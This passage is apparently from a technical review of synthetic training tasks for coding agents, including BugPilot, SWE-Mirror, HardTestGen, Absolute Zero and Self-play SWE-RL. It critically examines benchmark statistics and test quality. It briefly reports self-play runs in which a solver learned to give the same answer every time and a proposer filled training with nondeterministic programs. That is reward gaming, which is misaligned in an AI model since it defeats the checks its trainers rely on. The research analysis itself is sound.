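| First round, then accidental bugs | 51.9% | 40.4% |
| First round, then reinforcement learning on accidental bugs | 52.4% | 42.2% |
| All data except requested bugs, about 9,000 trajectories | 54.6% | 45.3% |

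The second-round comparison is well designed because it used the same teacher, scaffold and number of added trajectories throughout. Accidental bugs did best, but they beat R2E-Gym by only 1.2 points, or six benchmark tasks. Averaging over three test runs reduces the noise from testing but not from training, and the researchers appear to have trained each model only once. The smaller model's score fell by 0.7 points after the same fine-tuning, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

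The lead also disappears if a model gets three tries at each problem. The model trained on accidental bugs then solves 64.4% of problems at least once, compared with 64.6% for the model trained on SWE-smith and 65.0% for the one trained on requested bugs. However, it solves 39.4% of problems every time, compared with 36.6% and 33.0% for the other two. If the effect is real, the model may have become more consistent rather than able to repair new kinds of bug.

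The benchmark can't show whether practice on large changes helps with problems that span several files, because all of these models solved, on average, one or fewer of the 40 such problems. The model trained on accidental bugs solved 1.7% of them, compared with 2.5% for the models trained on SWE-smith or R2E-Gym.

The results for reinforcement learning are somewhat more promising, with gains of 2.5 and 1.1 points for the two models. Sonwane and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on the tasks from the first round brought no significant gain. But the student had already imitated Claude's successful attempts at those tasks, so it may have had little left to learn from them. The runs also lasted only 25 steps. Liu and colleagues gained nearly 15 points from R2E-Gym tasks with a smaller model and a much longer run.

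The best scores came from training on all the data except the requested bugs. These models had about 3,400 more trajectories than the first-round models, and no model received the same amount of data without accidental bugs. Their scores therefore can't show how much the accidental bugs contributed. (The paper's abstract gives 54.6% for the 14-billion-parameter model as well, but the tables give 45.3%.)

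In the abstract of a revised version for the ICLR conference, Sonwane and colleagues claim a lead of "over 4%" compared with training on SWE-smith and R2E-Gym bugs. In the original tables, only the models trained on all the data lead the first-round models by that many points. The figure could refer to that lead, to the two-point gain from 49.9 to 51.9, which is a relative increase of about 4%, or to a new experiment.

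The choice of teacher mattered far more than the choice of bugs. GPT-5 solved more tasks of every kind than Claude, but a student trained on GPT-5's trajectories scored only 31.4%, more than 18 points below the first-round model trained on Claude's. On R2E-Gym and SWE-smith tasks, GPT-5 averaged less than one explanatory message per attempt, while Claude averaged more than 30. Sonwane and colleagues think the student needs these explanations to learn when to take each action.

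### Real issues moved to another project

*SWE-Mirror* (Wang, Zan and colleagues, 2025), published a month before BugPilot, describes another way to get realistic bugs. The method takes a real issue from one project and recreates it in a similar project that already has a working installation. For example, the leap-year complaint could become a bug in an appointment scheduler.

A model first summarises the original issue without project-specific details such as file names. It then writes tests that a second project currently passes, changes that project's code so that the tests fail, and writes a problem statement. People contributed the surrounding code and the idea for the bug, but a model wrote the defect, the fail-to-pass tests and the statement. The model therefore writes more of the task than in SWE-smith or BugPilot, where people wrote the tests.

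The method produced valid tasks from 46% of 400 hand-picked issues, 100 for each of four programming languages. The rate was 68% for Python but 28% for Rust, where the model's changes often prevented the program from compiling. Three people compared the 184 resulting tasks with the original issues. They judged 115 highly consistent, 41 moderately consistent and 21 inconsistent, and reached no majority on the other seven. Because these issues were hand-picked, the full collection of 60,671 tasks may be less faithful to the original issues. The ratings also don't measure whether the new tests accept all correct repairs.

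Training on the collection helped, but Wang and colleagues did not directly compare it with training on planted bugs. Their 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.2% to 52.2%, though nearly half of its 12,456 training trajectories came from SWE-rebench, a separate collection of real issues. With 4,096 trajectories from mirrored tasks alone, the model reached 35.6%. SWE-smith's model of the same size scored 40.2% with 5,016 trajectories. The scaffolds and the amount of text the models could read differed, so the comparison doesn't show that planted bugs are better, but it provides no evidence that realism helped.

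Sonwane and colleagues point out that their model nearly matched the 52.2% with only 5% as many bugs. This overstates their advantage because Wang and colleagues collected trajectories from only 15,000 of their 60,000 tasks and started from an older model, which solved 6.2% of the benchmark before training, compared with 25.0% for Qwen3.

### Learning to break code from real fixes

*SWE-Hub* (2026) explains the shortcomings of planted bugs differently, arguing that a local edit usually causes a failure close to the edit. It describes one agent that plants bugs whose symptoms appear elsewhere in the system and another that writes bug reports without revealing the cause.

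*SWE-at-Scale*, from October 2026, instead trains a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to reverse 13,407 real fixes from 688 projects. The model can then break other files in similar ways. In a second version, the trained model describes the bug in words, and another model makes the edits without being told that they will cause a bug. The existing tests serve as the verifier, as in SWE-smith.

Engineers judged the first version's bugs more likely to occur in practice than real ones in 55.9% of pairs. The figure was 61.2% for the second version and at most 51.8% for LM Rewrite. The second version's bugs therefore seem more plausible to engineers, but this doesn't mean they imitate real bugs more closely than LM Rewrite's do, because the rate would be about 50% if planted bugs were indistinguishable from real ones.

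The researchers also used several methods to make tasks from the same files as the SWE-bench Verified bugs, and had four newer models try to solve them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the changes for LM Modify, LM Rewrite and the accidental bugs. The table also includes DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 new tasks that human experts wrote.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
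|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 92% | 70% | 94% | 97% |
| DeepSWE | 54% | 24% | 63% | 59% |
| LM Modify | 80% | 36% | 58% | 64% |
| LM Rewrite | 68% | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Accidental bugs | 59% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48% | 32% | 42% | 44% |
| SWE-at-Scale, bug described first | 33% | 17% | 35% | 37% |

Every kind of new bug was harder than the benchmark's own bugs in the same files. Part of the gap may be because models had memorised fixes from the benchmark and because the bug reports in the synthesized tasks were not screened.

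Accidental bugs were easier than LM Rewrite bugs for three of the four solvers, unlike in the BugPilot paper, where they were much harder than SWE-smith's mixture. But the solve rates on accidental bugs are all multiples of 1/29, so they probably come from just 29 tasks. That would make the margin of error too wide to tell with much confidence which kind of bug is easier.

SWE-at-Scale's training does seem to increase variety. The researchers broke each of 50 files 200 times and measured the variety of bug types per file as entropy, which is higher when there are more types and when they are more equally common. The average was 2.06 bits for SWE-at-Scale, equivalent to about four equally common types, and 1.22 bits for LM Modify, equivalent to a little over two. A model again helps to define the types. The researchers did not train a solver on the tasks, so the effect of this variety on training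 is unknown.

In the same comparison, each usable accidental bug took about 2.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), over a hundred times as many as a SWE-at-Scale bug. If there were 29 usable bugs, the method worked for only about 6% of the 500 starting points, even with five attempts at each. Sonwane and colleagues had expected their method to work less well as models improve, because better models break fewer tests. They suggest letting the student write the features instead, so that it learns from its own mistakes. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a related method that turns a solver's failed repairs into new bugs.

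## HardTestGen: model-written tests for programming contests

For repository bugs, researchers have had to estimate the accuracy of model-written tests from other models' judgements or from small samples checked by hand. Programming contests are easier to study because the websites that host them give a trusted verdict on any submitted program. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used these verdicts to measure how well a model writes tests for contest problems.

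To solve a contest problem, a contestant writes a program that reads an input and prints an answer within a time limit. In one problem from the Japanese site AtCoder, the input is a row of up to 100,000 squares, each with a height. A player starts on any square and keeps moving right as long as the next square is no higher than the current one. The program must print the largest possible number of moves. The site runs each submission on hidden inputs and accepts it only if every answer is correct and arrives in time.

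### How public training sets got their tests

Most contest sites keep their hidden tests private. Codeforces, one of the largest, shows them after a contest but cuts them off after about 400 characters (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). Long inputs are often the ones that expose slow programs. Submitting every training attempt to the site would take far too long, so people who build training sets need their own tests.

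APPS, a collection from 2021, uses tests copied from the web. Li and colleagues built CodeContests to train their AlphaCode system. They took the tests that Codeforces shows and made more by changing the inputs slightly at random, such as by increasing a number by one. They kept a changed input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. For TACO, from 2023, a language model wrote the inputs directly. People wrote the problems in all these collections.

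He and colleagues report that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong, and that 46% of those that pass the CodeContests tests are correct but too slow. The same percentages appear in a small check by Li and colleagues, who took 50 problems from each collection that their model had apparently solved and examined one accepted program for each by hand. In that check, 46% of the CodeContests programs were either wrong or too slow and 4% gave wrong answers, so about 42% were correct but too slow.

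With only 50 programs, each of the larger percentages could be off by about 14 points. The programs also came from a weak model with one billion parameters, which had 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem. With that many attempts, even a weak model is likely to write a wrong program that passes the tests. A stronger model's accepted programs would probably be wrong less often.

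The check did not cover false rejections. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error by running 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts on tests for 10,166 CodeContests problems. For more than 4,000 of the problems, the original tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. A model training on one of these problems would almost never earn a reward, even for correct solutions.

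One cause is that many of the randomly changed inputs break the problem's rules. For example, a program might have to put tasks in order, under a rule that no two tasks depend on each other. If a changed input contains such a pair, there is no right answer, and a correct program may crash. Only 67.1% of the generated inputs passed a model-written check of the rules. The other main cause is that some problems have several right answers, but CodeContests recognises only the one it stores.

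### How HardTestGen makes a test

He and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the tests, at an average cost of $0.23 per problem. They gave it the problem statement and a correct program that a person wrote. The model first writes a *validator*, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. In the squares problem, for example, the validator would reject a row of 200,000 squares.

GPT-4o then writes ten small inputs directly, imitating the examples in the problem statement. For large inputs, it writes a program that generates them at random, because it can't reliably write out 100,000 numbers itself. The pipeline runs this program 20 times. When a problem has only a few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", random inputs might nearly always lead to "no", and a program that always printed "no" would pass. For these problems, the model instead writes a separate generator for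 each answer.

For adversarial inputs, the model describes flawed solutions that someone might plausibly write, then writes generators for inputs that would make them fail. In the squares problem, for example, a simple solution starts from every square in turn and walks right until the heights rise. With random heights, each walk ends after a step or two, so the program finishes quickly even on a long row. But if each of 100,000 squares is lower than the one before, every walk continues to the end of the row, so the program needs about five billion steps and runs out of time. A Qwen model wrote this slow solution, which passed TACO's tests and HardTestGen's small and random inputs. It failed only on a descending row from one of GPT-4o's adversarial generators.

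After the validator removes invalid inputs, the pipeline runs up to eight correct human-written programs on the rest. If two of the programs give the same output on more than 90% of these inputs, the matching outputs become the expected answers.

For 25.4% of the problems, the verifier can't just compare the program's output with the expected text. One AtCoder problem asks for the result of a division and allows an error of up to 0.001. TACO's tests rejected a correct program for it because they compared the text exactly. For such problems, GPT-4o writes a special judging function. The one for the AtCoder problem checks that the difference is small enough.

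These functions can be wrong too. *ScaleBox* (2026) compares model-written judging programs with human-written ones on 27 difficult problems. Every model's programs accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 84% of wrong ones. The best model's programs accepted 96.3% and rejected 88.5%. Those programs came from a different pipeline, so HardTestGen's may be more or less accurate.

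The method depends on human-written solutions. GPT-4o reads one while writing the validator and the inputs, and the pipeline runs several to get the expected answers. Of the 47,100 problems that He and colleagues collected, 32,500 had a solution and a suitable format, and the pipeline produced tests for 26,600 of these. The most common reason for failure, affecting 6.6% of the 32,500, was that all the supposedly correct solutions were wrong.

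He and colleagues also tried a version without human solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a slow program that tries every possibility, which is usually easier to get right than a fast one. This program supplied the answers for ten small inputs. An eleventh input, of the maximum size, checked only whether a submission finished in time. On 165 AtCoder problems, these tests accepted 17.7% of wrong programs and rejected 2.2% of correct ones. An earlier method, in which the model also wrote the answers, accepted 32.5% of the wrong programs. He and colleagues do not report how the full method did on the same problems, so we can't tell how much accuracy the human solutions add. *X-Coder* (2026), where models also write the problems and solutions, reports that 5.27% of individual tests had the wrong expected result.

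### Agreement with official verdicts

To measure accuracy, He and colleagues had three models write ten programs each for 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder. They also took ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. *Precision* is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. The table gives precision and then recall, in percent, for TACO, CodeContests and HardTests, the collection He and colleagues made with HardTestGen. Difficulty levels run from 1 (beginner) to 7 (national olympiad).

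| Programs written by | Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 96 / 80 | 76 / 81 | 54 / 65 | 18 / 90 |
| | CodeContests | 93 / 93 | 64 / 86 | 39 / 66 | 11 / 100 |
| | HardTests | 95 / 98 | 95 / 98 | 71 / 75 | 56 / 95 |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 100 / 76 | 97 / 76 | 91 / 75 | 63 / 75 |
| | CodeContests | 99 / 94 | 95 / 86 | 87 / 84 | 58 / 92 |
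| | HardTests | 99 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 93 | 82 / 96 |
| People | TACO | 96 / 89 | 91 / 82 | 76 / 79 | 62 / 74 |
| | CodeContests | 94 / 90 | 87 / 90 | 73 / 85 | 57 / 80 |
| | HardTests | 93 / 94 | 85 / 95 | 74 / 94 | 64 / 89 |

On programs written by models, HardTests did better on nearly every measure, and its lead in precision was largest on hard problems. Even so, at the hardest level, 44% of the small Qwen model's accepted programs were wrong. That estimate is rough because the model probably wrote only about 20 correct programs at that level, judging by the recall figures, which are all multiples of 5%.

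HardTests loses its advantage in precision on human-written programs, averaging 79.1% to TACO's 81.5%, but it still rejects far fewer correct programs. He and colleagues attribute the lost advantage to inefficiency being a more common fault in models' programs than in people's. Among the wrong programs, 30.0% of the models' and 14.9% of the people's ran out of time. HardTests is particularly good at catching slow programs because of its large and adversarial inputs. With the small inputs alone, average precision on the Qwen model's programs was 42%. Adding the random and balanced inputs raised it to 65%, and adding the adversarial ones raised it to 79%, while recall fell by less than one percentage point.

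The way He and colleagues chose programs to submit to Codeforces may exaggerate all the error rates. They submitted half of the programs for problems on which the three test sets disagreed, but only 5% where the sets agreed, and they do not mention correcting for this. The AtCoder results avoid the problem because AtCoder's official tests used to be public, so they could run them directly. On AtCoder problems, HardTests averaged 85% precision on the Qwen model's programs, compared with 71% for TACO.

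The official tests are still much more thorough. When He and colleagues randomly removed 60% of the tests for 500 AtCoder problems, precision fell by 0.6 points for the official tests and by 5.9 for HardTests. They take this as a sign that HardTests is less repetitive. It also suggests that many wrong programs fail only a few of its tests, so programs with slightly different mistakes might pass.

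### A less favourable measurement

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, also tested HardTests and found it much less accurate. They used 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct, for 7,538 problems that appear in all four of the older collections:

| Tests | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Agreement with official verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 72.9% |
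| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 79.9% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 80.7% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 81.0% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | 91.1% |

HardTests accepted the largest share of wrong programs and was barely more accurate overall than TACO. It also rejected 26% of correct human programs, whereas He and colleagues' figures imply about 7%. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they used different problems, and their submissions probably included languages other than Python, the only language in He and colleagues' human programs. Old submissions may also behave differently when run on a new system. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an exact copy of Codeforces' Windows set-up, built to avoid such errors.

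The original CodeContests tests accepted the fewest wrong programs of the older sets, but tests can also achieve this by rejecting almost every program, correct or not. Wang and colleagues found thousands of problems where the tests come close to rejecting everything. At the rates in the table, about 87% of the programs that CodeContests accepts are correct, compared with 86% for HardTests, but CodeContests accepts only 54% of all correct programs, while HardTests accepts 74%.

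AutoCode's main addition is a step that tests the validators and judging programs themselves. For each problem, a model writes three of each, along with 40 trial cases for each kind, and the pipeline keeps the program of each kind that does best. Some of AutoCode's ten-point lead over HardTests may come from a better model, since Zhou and colleagues used o3 and HardTests was made with GPT-4o. When He and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 4 Sonnet in HardTestGen, precision at the hardest level they tested rose from 84% to 93%.

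In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues compare AutoCode's nearly 99% agreement with official verdicts to HardTests' 81%, but these numbers come from different experiments. The 99% is for 720 newer problems, with tests by GPT-5 and submissions by language models, and they could not run the older methods on those problems. On the problems where both methods were run, AutoCode agrees with the official verdict 91.1% of the time. That may not be enough for a weak solver. If only one attempt in 20 is correct, AutoCode's error rates on these problems would make 45% of the accepted programs wrong.

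More recent methods improve tests by trying them on programs known to be wrong. *CodeContests-O* (2026) describes a model that revises its tests based on which correct submissions they reject and which wrong ones they accept. This requires even more human data than HardTestGen, because someone must supply wrong submissions and their verdicts as well as correct solutions. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that the CodeContests+ tests are too similar, and expands them to about 200 tests per problem, with more variety.

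### Training with better and worse tests

He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems that are in both TACO and HardTests. One model trained with TACO's tests and the other with HardTests', while the problems and settings stayed the same. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the same model on its own attempts at 4,989 problems, using attempts that HardTests accepted, attempts that it rejected, or a random mixture. They evaluated every model on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest-style problems:

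| Training | Solved at first attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |
| Fine-tuning on rejected attempts | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuning on random attempts | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning on accepted attempts | 36.0% | 60.0% |

In reinforcement learning, the model trained with HardTests did better than the one trained with TACO. The gap at the first attempt is less than three problems, which could easily be chance. Within ten attempts it is eight problems, which is stronger evidence but not conclusive. If the two models got different results on 20 problems, for example, the gap would typically be four or five problems even if the models were equally good. He and colleagues also appear to have trained only one model with each set of tests.

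In *HardTestGen*, a conference poster about the same work, He, Choi and colleagues (2026) conclude that "bad rewards are worse than no RL". The evidence is weak. After training with TACO's tests, the model's first-attempt score fell by 1.5 points, or less than two problems, and the model solved one more problem than before within ten attempts.

The fine-tuning results show less about the value of accurate tests. All three models did worse on the first attempt than before training. The model trained on accepted attempts had the best results of the three, which supports filtering, but the one trained on random attempts did worse than the one trained on rejected attempts. The experiment also used only HardTests as the filter, so it can't show whether less accurate tests would have worked as well.

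Wang and colleagues provide further evidence from a larger model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained by reinforcement learning with either the original CodeContests tests or their own. They report using the same problems for both. The new tests raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. These scores average 15 answers per problem, which reduces evaluation noise. The gains are small considering how many correct programs the original tests reject. One possible reason is that a problem with tests that no correct program can pass mostly wastes computing rather than teaching the model something false.

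For the version with new tests, Wang and colleagues kept only problems on which those tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. The result therefore shows the benefit only of model-written tests that passed this accuracy check.

### Why repository tests are harder to write

A contest problem specifies exactly what a valid input looks like, so a model can write a program to check inputs. The issue reports behind repository tasks are often much vaguer. For those tasks, the difficulty is deciding what the software should do, and generating more inputs would not fix that.

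Contest tests also check only what a program prints, so they can't reject a solution because it lacks a helper function with a particular name, as some repository tests do. A contest program normally gives the same output for the same input, whereas the behaviour of a repository's code may depend on files, settings or earlier actions. He et al. leave problems of that kind to future work.

Repository tasks also come with fewer correct solutions, usually a single reference fix, whereas HardTestGen can compare up to eight independent programs. If a test requires an accidental detail of that fix, a person or model has to write another correct solution to reveal the mistake, as models did in the audits of SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym.

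Finally, repositories have no official judge, so developers can't easily find out which of their tests are bad. Wang and colleagues could discard problems whose tests disagreed too often with known verdicts, but the closest equivalent for repositories is a maintainer's review, which is slow. The idea behind the adversarial inputs does carry over, as GPT-5's extra tests for SWE-bench Verified showed, but people had to correct some of those tests by hand.

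## Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL: models that set their own tasks

HardTestGen generated tests for problems that people had set. In self-play, a model sets the problems too, then trains on its own attempts to solve them. The proposer and the solver are usually the same model with different instructions, so the tasks can change as the model improves. With a fixed collection such as SWE-smith, more of the tasks become too easy to teach the model anything as it improves.

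### Puzzles that the Python interpreter can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained models on small Python puzzles that the models had invented. Each puzzle involves a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. For example, a program might add up the odd numbers in a list, so the input [3, 4, 5] gives 8. There are three kinds of puzzle:

- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
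- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that fits. Any list with odd numbers that add up to 8 would be right.
- In *induction*, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Further examples, which it can't see, decide whether the program is right.

The model writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program on that input to get the output, so nobody has to write the answer. The pipeline rejects programs that crash, use certain modules, or give different outputs on two runs. This makes the verifier close to exact for deduction and abduction. Induction puzzles can still be unfair, because several programs may fit the visible examples and nothing checks the description.

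Absolute Zero starts from a single program, which returns its input unchanged. For each new deduction or abduction puzzle, the model is shown six earlier puzzles and asked to write a different one.

The model attempts each new puzzle eight times. The proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the fraction of attempts that succeed, except that the reward is 0 if every attempt fails. The reward is therefore 0.875 for a puzzle solved once, 0.5 for one solved four times, and 0 for one solved every time.

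### Self-play compared with human data

Zhao and colleagues trained several models this way and tested them on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best model trained on collected problems. Its lead was 0.3 points on coding alone.

These leads are between models with different starting points. When the starting model is the same, the results are mixed:

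| Starting model | After self-play | Best result with collected problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.2% | 20.5% |

Self-play did better only with the Coder model, and most of that lead came from mathematics, with a lead of 1.6 points on coding. The model it was compared with had trained on 22,000 coding problems from AceCoder, a project that synthesizes tests automatically, so this isn't purely a comparison with human-built tasks. Each score also comes from one answer per problem, and some of the mathematics benchmarks are small. The results suggest that self-made puzzles can be about as useful as collected problems for short, self-contained questions, but none of the benchmarks involved repairing a repository.

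Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the proposer's training matters. When they trained only the solver, the first model in the table scored 45.4%, a loss of 1.4 points. When they stopped showing the proposer its earlier puzzles, the score fell by 3.0 points. Showing the proposer its earlier puzzles seems to have helped more than rewarding it for good ones, although these differences are small for single runs.

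### Whether self-play stalls or loses variety

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that a model that writes its own tasks tends to produce neat, familiar ones that resemble its original training data, and too few that are rare but demanding. The argument concerns subjects where no program can check the answer, so it may apply less to code.

Zhao and colleagues measured variety by comparing the structure of new programs with that of earlier ones and by counting how often the same answer recurred. Variety increased by both measures during training, and the programs became more complex. But when the solver rewrote programs from examples, its versions were slightly simpler on average, and the researchers concluded that the proposer often made its code look more convoluted than necessary.

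*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the model's entropy fell during Absolute Zero training, meaning that it concentrated on fewer possible continuations. In a small model, entropy fell less when the proposer was left untrained. Lower entropy leaves the model less room to explore, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the puzzles became repetitive, and ordinary reinforcement learning also lowers entropy.

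More direct evidence comes from R-Zero, a self-play system that rewards agreement among the solver's answers instead of checking them. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that R-Zero's proposer stagnates early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. *R-Diverse* (2026) also links collapse in self-play to a lack of real diversity, and reports that enforcing diversity let improvement continue.

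*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without the interpreter's check on new tasks. The check requires a program to run and give the same output twice. On Absolute Zero's deduction puzzles, the model scored about 14% before training and 67% to 71% after training with the check. Without the check, accuracy fell below 1% in all four versions tested.

The collapse had two causes. Some versions rewarded the solver for agreeing with its other answers, and it learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. The others checked answers with the interpreter, but the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output could vary from run to run. In a simpler language where every program has only one possible output, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting score, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse.

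The experiment may make Absolute Zero look more fragile than it is. In Pu and colleagues' formula, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solve rate even when the solve rate is 0, so an unanswerable puzzle earns the maximum. Absolute Zero gives no reward for such puzzles. The check still clearly matters, and it takes little compute when an interpreter can do it. Pu and colleagues also report that runs with the check eventually stop improving because the proposer's ability to invent new problems is limited.

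### The five files that define a bug

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues argue that a person who could learn only from a Python interpreter would come to know Python well but never find out how real software is built. Their proposer works in real repositories instead.

It receives a container with a repository and everything the code depends on, but no issue reports and no instructions for running the tests. It has to explore the code, find out how to test it, and submit five files:

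| File | Purpose | Example in the calendar library |
|---|---|---|
| Bug patch | Breaks the code | Removes the leap-year rule and the week-numbering code |
| Test script | Runs the chosen tests | Runs the tests for dates and weeks |
| List of test files | Names the files to restore before scoring | Lists the date and week test files |
| Test parser | Turns the output into a verdict for each test | Records that the leap-day test failed |
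| Test-weakening patch | Removes or loosens tests that would reveal the bug | Deletes the test that expects 366 days |

The solver starts with the broken code and the weakened tests. It also sees the weakening patch in reverse, which shows the tests it has to satisfy. This patch replaces a written bug report, which Wei and colleagues left out because the quality of free text is hard to evaluate automatically. The solver gets no version history, so it can't look up the fix there. The pipeline restores the original test files before scoring the solver's patch, so changing them doesn't help.

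As in SWE-smith, letting the solver see the tests makes the tasks fairer, but probably gives it less practice at reproducing a bug from a written issue, which it needs to do on SWE-bench.

### Checking that a bug is sound

The pipeline runs a series of checks before it accepts a bug:

- The listed test files exist in the original repository and include every file that the weakening patch changes.
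- The parser reliably turns the test output into a verdict for each test.
- Enough tests pass on the original code.
- The bug patch changes at least a set number of files.
- Enough of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place.
- Some of those failures disappear when the tests are weakened.
- Every file in the bug patch contributes to the failures.

The last check, *inverse mutation testing*, starts from the fully broken code and restores one changed file at a time. Each restoration must make at least one failing test pass. Suppose the proposer breaks the leap-year rule in one file and week numbering in another, then changes only a comment in a third. Restoring the third file makes no failing test pass, so the pipeline rejects the bug. Without this check, a proposer could reach the required number of changed files with irrelevant edits.

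The check also appears to exclude some bugs that would make good practice. If the leap-day test passes only when two files are both correct, and the proposer breaks both, restoring either file alone leaves the test failing. The bug is then valid only if restoring each file alone fixes some other test. Accepted multi-file bugs are therefore partly collections of separate faults, whereas real repairs can be hard because changes in different files have to work together.

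None of the checks measure whether the chosen tests would catch a wrong repair. The tests come from the original project, so they can have the same gaps as SWE-smith's tests.

### Bugs made from failed repairs

The proposer makes many of its bugs by deleting code, so repairing them mostly means writing the missing parts again. To add variety, Wei and colleagues also turn the solver's failed repairs into new tasks, which they call *higher-order bugs*.

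In the calendar library, the solver might restore the leap-year rule but wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year. If a test catches this, the repair fails. The pipeline leaves the faulty patch in the code and has the solver start again from there, without the context of its earlier attempt. The new bug is unintentional, much like BugPilot's accidental bugs.

If the second repair also fails, the pipeline doesn't turn that failed attempt into a third task, because repeated failures are more likely to resemble bugs it already has.

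### How the proposer's reward depends on difficulty

The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate *s*, usually measured over eight attempts:

- −1 if the bug fails the consistency checks
- −*a* if *s* is 0 or 1
- 1 − (1 + *a*)*s* if *s* is between 0 and 1

Wei and colleagues set *a* to 0.8. A bug with a solve rate of 0.25 therefore earns 1 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.55, while one with a solve rate of 0.75 earns 1 − 1.8 × 0.75 = −0.35. The full range is:

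| Successful attempts out of 8 | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | −0.35 |
| 8 | −0.80 |

The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, but aiming for that rate is risky because the solver may by chance fail every time. If the solver's true chance of success is *p*, the proposer's expected reward is 1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸, where the last term accounts for the reward lost when all eight attempts fail. The expected reward is highest at *p* ≈ 0.26, close to the paper's value of around 0.2. Changing *a* only affects how these rewards compare with the penalty of −1 for an invalid bug, so the best *p* stays the same.

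The proposer thus has an incentive to set tasks that the solver completes somewhat less than half the time, although in the simplest version of GRPO the solver's learning signal is strongest at a 50% solve rate. A test that passes at random a quarter of the time also earns the proposer the same reward as a difficult bug that the solver fixes a quarter of the time.

### Results against tasks with human issues and tests

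Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro after 150 training steps. Both benchmarks use written issues, which the model never saw during self-play, so at least some of what it learned carried over.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model in the same containers, with the same settings and number of steps, but gave it issue reports and tests that people had written or curated. They report that self-play was ahead on both benchmarks throughout training. The main text shows the size of the lead only in a graph.

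A lead of up to four points between any two models on SWE-bench Verified could be chance at a single stage of training. A lead that persists through training is harder to explain by noise in the tests. But all the measurements come from the same two training runs, so another pair of runs might give a different lead. Wei and colleagues don't mention repeating either run.

Even if the lead is real, it doesn't show that models invent better problems than people encounter. Self-play can generate many different bugs from each container, while the human tasks are a fixed set. The self-play solver also sees the tests it has to pass, while unfair hidden tests may have held back the model trained on human tasks. Wei and colleagues don't describe an audit of those tasks. Training on the human tasks with their tests visible would be an informative further comparison.

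### Which parts of self-play matter

Wei and colleagues also trained several variants, averaging the results over the 1,231 tasks of the two benchmarks. The variant that did worst just asked the proposer for a bug, and the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better. The best results came from mixing that instruction with one to undo selected changes from the project's history. The variety of the bugs depended heavily on the researchers' instructions and on past work by human programmers.

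Training on a fixed stock of bugs from earlier self-play runs also did worse than full self-play. Wei and colleagues conclude that tasks need to evolve along with the model. But the model in this variant got neither new bugs nor practice in finding tests and breaking code, and either lack could explain the difference. Practice in making bugs isn't enough by itself, since training only the proposer made the model worse at repairs.

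Solver feedback added almost nothing in Self-play SWE-RL. The model did nearly as well when every valid bug earned the proposer 1 and every invalid bug −1, regardless of difficulty. Wei and colleagues suspect that a solve rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the proposer to learn what makes a bug hard. Training the proposer also had only a small effect in Absolute Zero. In both systems, a steady supply of valid and varied tasks seems to matter more than aiming for an ideal solve rate.

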